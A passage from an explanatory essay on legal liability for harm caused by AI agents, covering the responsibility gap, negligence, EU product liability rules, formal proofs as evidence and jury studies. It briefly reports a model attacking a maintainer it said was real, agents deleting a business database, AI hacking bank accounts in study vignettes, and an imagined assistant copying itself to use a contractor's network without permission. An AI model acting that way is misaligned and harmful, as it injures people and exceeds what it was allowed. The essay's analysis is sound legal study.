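With language models, it isn't clear what counts as a belief. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer, it answered that the maintainer was a real person, yet it attacked when working from the same summary. A court would probably infer that a human employee who did this knew the maintainer was real and went ahead anyway. But the model's answers and attacks came from separate runs with different prompts, so the answers may not reflect anything that influenced the attacks. The model's written reasoning during an attack is closer to the decision, but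 Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it may not reflect what influenced the attack either.

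## What would such proofs change for the people who may be liable?

An agent can't pay damages, whatever investigators conclude about its intentions, so a victim needs a person or company to hold liable. But if a trained agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user could have predicted, it seems unfair to blame either of them.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that people hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible because the operator controls it, and that control depends on predicting what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that its maker didn't write and may be unable to read. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

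Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a robot commits a war crime, its programmers can reply that they warned of such errors, and the officer who sent it can reply that it chose its own target. Punishing the robot achieves nothing because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be wrong.

### Who can answer for the agent?

One view is that the organisation using an agent should be responsible for the agent's actions, as an employer is for its staff's. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that a company that would be liable for a human writer's mistakes should be equally liable when an AI system does the writing. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace people with AI to escape liability.

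Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and because the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, the employer became liable for the other defendants' shares too. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, any fault a jury assigned to the agent would be added to its deployer's share in the same way.

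Another reply, from EU lawmakers, is that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This reverses Matthias's argument, because the maker chose the unpredictability that seemed to excuse them.

Users can share responsibility as well. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes agents that copy their user's attitude to risk from agents whose attitude the developer fixes. If an agent copies a reckless user's attitude, both the user and the developer who allowed this have contributed to what the agent does.

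These replies work better for compensation than for blame. A legislature can make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen, but on Porter and colleagues' account nobody is morally responsible for such harm.

### What a proof adds

The invoice proof is a counterexample to Matthias's assumption that people can't control what they can't predict. Nobody can predict what the language model will propose, but the company still controls the total that the model can spend. Somebody therefore has enough control to answer for harms that the specification rules out.

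A proof also makes some of the remaining risks easier to foresee, because it states the assumptions it depends on. If a developer has written down that one check must finish before the next begins, they can hardly claim later that harm from two copies running at once was unforeseeable.

But the invoice specification does not cover which supplier gets the money. If the agent pays the wrong one, the company will ask why the check compares only totals, and the developer will answer that the company approved the specification. The proof shifts the dispute to the choice of specification without settling it. This still helps, because a person chose the specification on a known date, usually in writing, whereas nobody chose the individual weights of a neural network. It helps less if an AI system wrote the specification and nobody read it.

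Listing an assumption doesn't oblige anybody to keep it true. The bank must execute each payment once because its contract with the company requires it, whether or not a theorem relies on this. Khan's spending limit assumes that prices stay fixed during a session. If the provider never promised fixed prices, whoever relied on the theorem bears the risk. Companies could therefore use the list of assumptions to decide what their contracts need to cover.

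### Reasonable care

Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), courts judge this by industry standards, research and official guidance, and they expect more as knowledge improves. The policy brief notes that reasonable care is harder to judge when agents are involved. If an agent misunderstands an instruction, perhaps the user should have worded it better, or the developer should have built an agent that could cope with ambiguity.

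A proof is good evidence of care about the property it covers. The absence of one could also become evidence of carelessness as proofs get cheaper. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

> cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a flaw in a payment check has a 2% chance of causing a $900,000 loss, so the expected loss is $18,000. Under this formula, a developer can reasonably skip verifying the check if verification costs $50,000, but skipping it is negligent if AI tools reduce the cost to $2,000. The formula is harder to apply to the language model itself, because nobody knows the probability that the model will cause a given harm.

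A court can hold a company liable for failing to verify its software even if verification is not yet standard in the industry. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, which would have received the weather warnings. Tugboat owners did not generally supply radios at the time.

A proof attempt can also produce evidence against the company that paid for it. If a model checker finds a run in which the agent overspends and the company releases the agent anyway, the company can't deny that it knew. This might discourage companies from looking for flaws, unless courts treat failing to look just as severely.

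### When the agent is a defective product

Under *strict liability*, a producer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Parliament and Council's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies this rule to software, including cloud software. Its explanatory recitals name providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, given in the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), was "after 9 December". The old rules covered products marketed before that day, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

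Only individuals can claim under these rules, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. The rules exclude property used only for work and data used for work. The company in the invoice example and the business whose database two agents deleted therefore couldn't claim anything.

Individuals who lose only money are in the same position. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want.

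Suppose an assistant agent manages a family's files, and its developer has proved that the software never deletes a file unless the owner confirms. If the agent displays "Tidy up your storage?", the owner taps "Yes", and ten years of photographs disappear, the family can still claim compensation.

The theorem is correct, because the owner did confirm. But under the Directive a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by the expectations of the public and consider foreseeable carelessness by users, the effects of other products, and any ability the product has to keep learning. If people wouldn't expect "tidy up" to mean "destroy", the assistant is defective. A proof helps the developer here only if its specification captures what the public is entitled to expect.

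Listing the proof's assumptions won't protect the developer much, either. Under the recitals, a producer can't avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. Suppose the proof assumes that no other program can press the "Yes" button, but a hacker's program presses it. If this weakness makes the assistant less safe than people are entitled to expect, the developer owes the family full compensation, even though the hacker also caused the loss. A court can reduce the amount only if the family was also at fault, for example by ignoring a security update. Under a software contract of the kind described earlier, the blame would instead fall on whoever broke the assumption.

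The Directive partly settles who should pay for a bad specification. The maker of a component isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the instructions of the company that ordered the component. So if the assistant's developer dictated a faulty specification and a supplier proved that its component met it, the developer pays. The supplier's proof would be strong evidence that it delivered what the developer ordered. A producer also isn't liable if the defect results from obeying a legal requirement, which could matter if regulators start to prescribe specifications.

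If several companies are liable, the family can claim the whole amount from any of them. National law then determines how the companies divide it, and numerical shares of responsibility could help at that stage.

### Evidence and presumptions

The family must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the Directive, however, a court presumes that the product was defective if

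- the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

The second presumption also applies to a product that lacks logging required by law. If the case is so technical that proving a defect would be excessively difficult for the family, they may only have to show that a defect is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and add that claimants shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works.

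The producer can rebut all these presumptions, and a proof may be most useful for doing so. Suppose the family argues that the assistant probably deleted the photographs without asking. The developer can answer with the theorem if the developer also shows that the program covered by the proof was the one running and that the proof's assumptions held. The family can still argue that the message was misleading, which a judge can decide without knowing anything about neural networks.

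To obtain evidence, the family must present enough facts to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the producer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets, and can require the evidence to be presented in an understandable form. A proof suits that requirement well because the court needs to examine only the specification and the assumptions, although for software as complex as Signal's, an expert witness would still have to do this.

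People can bring claims up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A company that wants to rely on a proof therefore has to keep the proof, the exact version of the program it covers and a working proof checker for at least that long.

### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

A producer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the recitals, this depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the producer knew. For software, the relevant time also includes the period in which the producer can still supply updates. Countries may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or introduce new ones for particular products.

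A developer would be mistaken to argue from Rice's theorem that defects in AI systems are undiscoverable, because the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program. The defence concerns one defect in one program, and if a model checker could have found that defect within a few hours, it was discoverable.

The results about computing time give the developer a better defence. If only one input in 10^4,699 triggers the fault, and no known method could have narrowed the search, the fault may have been undiscoverable. After an accident, an expert who already knows the input can make the fault look obvious, so a court should ask what a search could have found beforehand. This defence will cover fewer cases as AI systems get better at finding proofs and counterexamples.

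### Gaps in the European rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Germany's parliament planned to vote on 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Consumers in Germany will be able to claim for lost data (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

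Austria is late in putting the directive into national law. Its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrian claimants may have to rely on the old law until parliament acts.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants who have to prove fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Both individuals and businesses could have used the directive, including the company in the invoice example.

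The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about bringing it back, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

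The Product Liability Directive covers only products that somebody has placed on the market or put into service. If an unreleased model escapes from a test and damages someone's computer, its developer could therefore argue that the Directive doesn't apply. Jahangir (2026) also discusses harm during testing with a campaigner and a member of parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

### Self-driving cars and the courts

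Britain has chosen to make liability for self-driving cars follow control. Interface explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the technology. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

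Interface proposes something similar for AI agents, with five levels of autonomy. The user keeps most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, liability begins to move to the developer at levels 3 and 4, and the developer and provider bear most of it at level 5. This makes sense when autonomy means the user has lost control, but the invoice agent could choose and time every payment itself while the company still set the spending limit. A court would need to ask who controlled the thing that went wrong, as well as how autonomous the agent was in general.

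The 2024 Act also requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Someone must translate that standard into mathematics before anyone can prove a theorem about it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an attempt to do this for the distance between cars.

An American jury has already divided fault for a crash involving a partly automated car. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Florida while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The division of fault therefore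 determined less than a fifth of the award against Tesla, which the company said it would appeal. Much of the trial was about how Tesla had described Autopilot and where it let drivers use it, and a proof about the software would not have settled either point.

Courts have had less trouble with AI systems that only produce text. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own promise of a discount. Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Neither decision required a formal analysis of the AI system's behaviour.

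No court is known to have relied on a mathematical proof of an AI agent's behaviour, so the legal effects described here are predictions from existing rules.

### How people assign fault

Juries decide many of these cases in the United States, and their intuitions may not match any of the formal measures. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American participants, who read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately on scales from 0 to 100, so the scores are not shares. One experiment varied who chose the goal (making money) and the means (hacking):

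| Who decided | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants mostly held the party who chose the illegal means responsible. Whether the AI system had also chosen the goal made little difference.

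They did, however, rate a person as more of a cause than an AI system that made the same decision. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, the person scored about 92 as a cause, compared with 80 for the AI system.

Another experiment also asked participants to judge the developer. In one version, the developer released the system even though its tests had shown that the system could attack banks. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer similarly in both cases. If juries reason the same way, a company gains little by avoiding a proof attempt for fear of the result.

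Carro and Lagnado also found that the description of the system affected the user's score as a cause. In the version where the AI system chose the means, the score was 51 when they described a single system and 25 when they described two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. A lawyer could therefore influence a jury by choosing how many components to describe.

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame that people place on an AI system. They gave each of 199 Americans two stories from a set of four, which included one about an AI system that deletes business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

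About 36% of participants whose answers passed the attention checks blamed the AI system in at least one story. Three of them gave identical first answers for a leaked manuscript, but one then divided the fault very differently from another:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (both) | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
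| Another's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss was $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's share, the victim receives $90,000 under the first of these second answers and $75,000 under the other, even though the victim's conduct is the same in both.

In 71 of the 97 cases where participants had blamed the AI system, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer. Part of this shift occurs because removing one party increases everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 26 of 95 cases. They had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

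A proof could have a similar effect. If jurors accept that an agent met its specification, they may look for someone else to blame, possibly the victim. Neither set of experiments tested this, because no participant saw a proof.

Under some American rules, a small change in a victim's share of fault can decide whether the victim gets any compensation. In some states, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, while in others the limit is 50% or 51%. The researchers explained such a rule to some participants and showed them how their percentages would affect the payments. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned about rules without thresholds. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

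Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that when deployers and users of generative AI have both been careless, the victim should be able to recover the full amount due from either. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence for this is limited because, for two of the four rules, fewer than half of the answers started close enough to the threshold for a test. The proposal also wouldn't help when the blame moves to the victim. For discrimination cases that involve automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law instead divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

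### Which agent did it?

All of this assumes that somebody knows which agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

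Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification connects each action to a human or company, which is enough to decide whom to sue. *Thick* identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise the right one. They think thick identification will matter when agents work for long periods without supervision, because penalising the agents' owners won't always prevent harm.

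Thin identification matters for proofs too, because a theorem about a program helps its developer only if the developer can show that this program acted, and not an older version or another company's agent with the same name. The specification must also make clear whether it applies to each copy of the program or to all copies together, since copies with separate spending limits can together spend more than any one limit allows.

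Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. Investigators could use the certificate to trace an action to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI managers to avoid breaking the law, because damages would use up money and computing power that the AI managers need for their goals.

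The certificates would solve much of the tracing problem, and they could also record which verified program was running. The argument about incentives is more speculative. An A-corp with almost no assets would have little to lose and couldn't pay its victims much, so the law would need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as it does for some risky businesses today. An agent that acts outside any A-corp, for example with stolen credentials, would be as hard to identify as it is now.

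### Should a certificate reduce liability?

If an independent body has checked a proof and certified the agent, the case for reducing the developer's liability is strongest in negligence. A developer who has proved the relevant property, and monitors whether the proof's assumptions still hold, has probably taken reasonable care against the risk that property addresses. If courts gave no credit for this, careful developers would face the same legal risk as careless ones. Small companies, which find open-ended liability hard to insure, would also benefit from knowing in advance what they have to do.

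The main objection is that the developer may choose what to prove. The invoice agent's developer could obtain a certificate for the spending limit and then ask for protection from liability when the agent pays a fraudster. Protection should therefore cover only the certified property, and should apply only if the developer discloses the specification and keeps the records needed to check the assumptions.

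Under strict liability, the case for a liability discount is weaker, because a useful proof already saves the developer money. If the proof prevents nine out of ten accidents, and each would have required $100,000 in compensation, the developer saves $900,000. Reducing liability for the tenth accident would only move loss to a victim who had no say in the specification. It would also give the developer less reason to make sure the proof's assumptions stay true.

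A valid certificate can also misdescribe the product being sold. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had European certification for its breast implants while it secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. A developer could similarly obtain a certificate for one program and run another.

EU law already limits how far a certificate can protect a producer from liability. A product that breaks a mandatory safety rule can be presumed defective, but a court only takes compliance into account and doesn't presume that a compliant product is safe. EU countries can't adopt weaker rules than the Directive unless it allows them to, so none could decide alone to exempt certified agents from the claims it covers. Producers can't exclude those claims by contract either.

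Businesses have more freedom to set their own terms when the only loss is money. In the invoice example, the company, the developer and the bank could agree that the developer is liable if two checks run at once, that the bank is liable if it executes a payment twice, and that the company bears the loss if an employee leaks the credentials. They would still have to agree who pays when the agent stays within its limit but sends the money to the wrong supplier.
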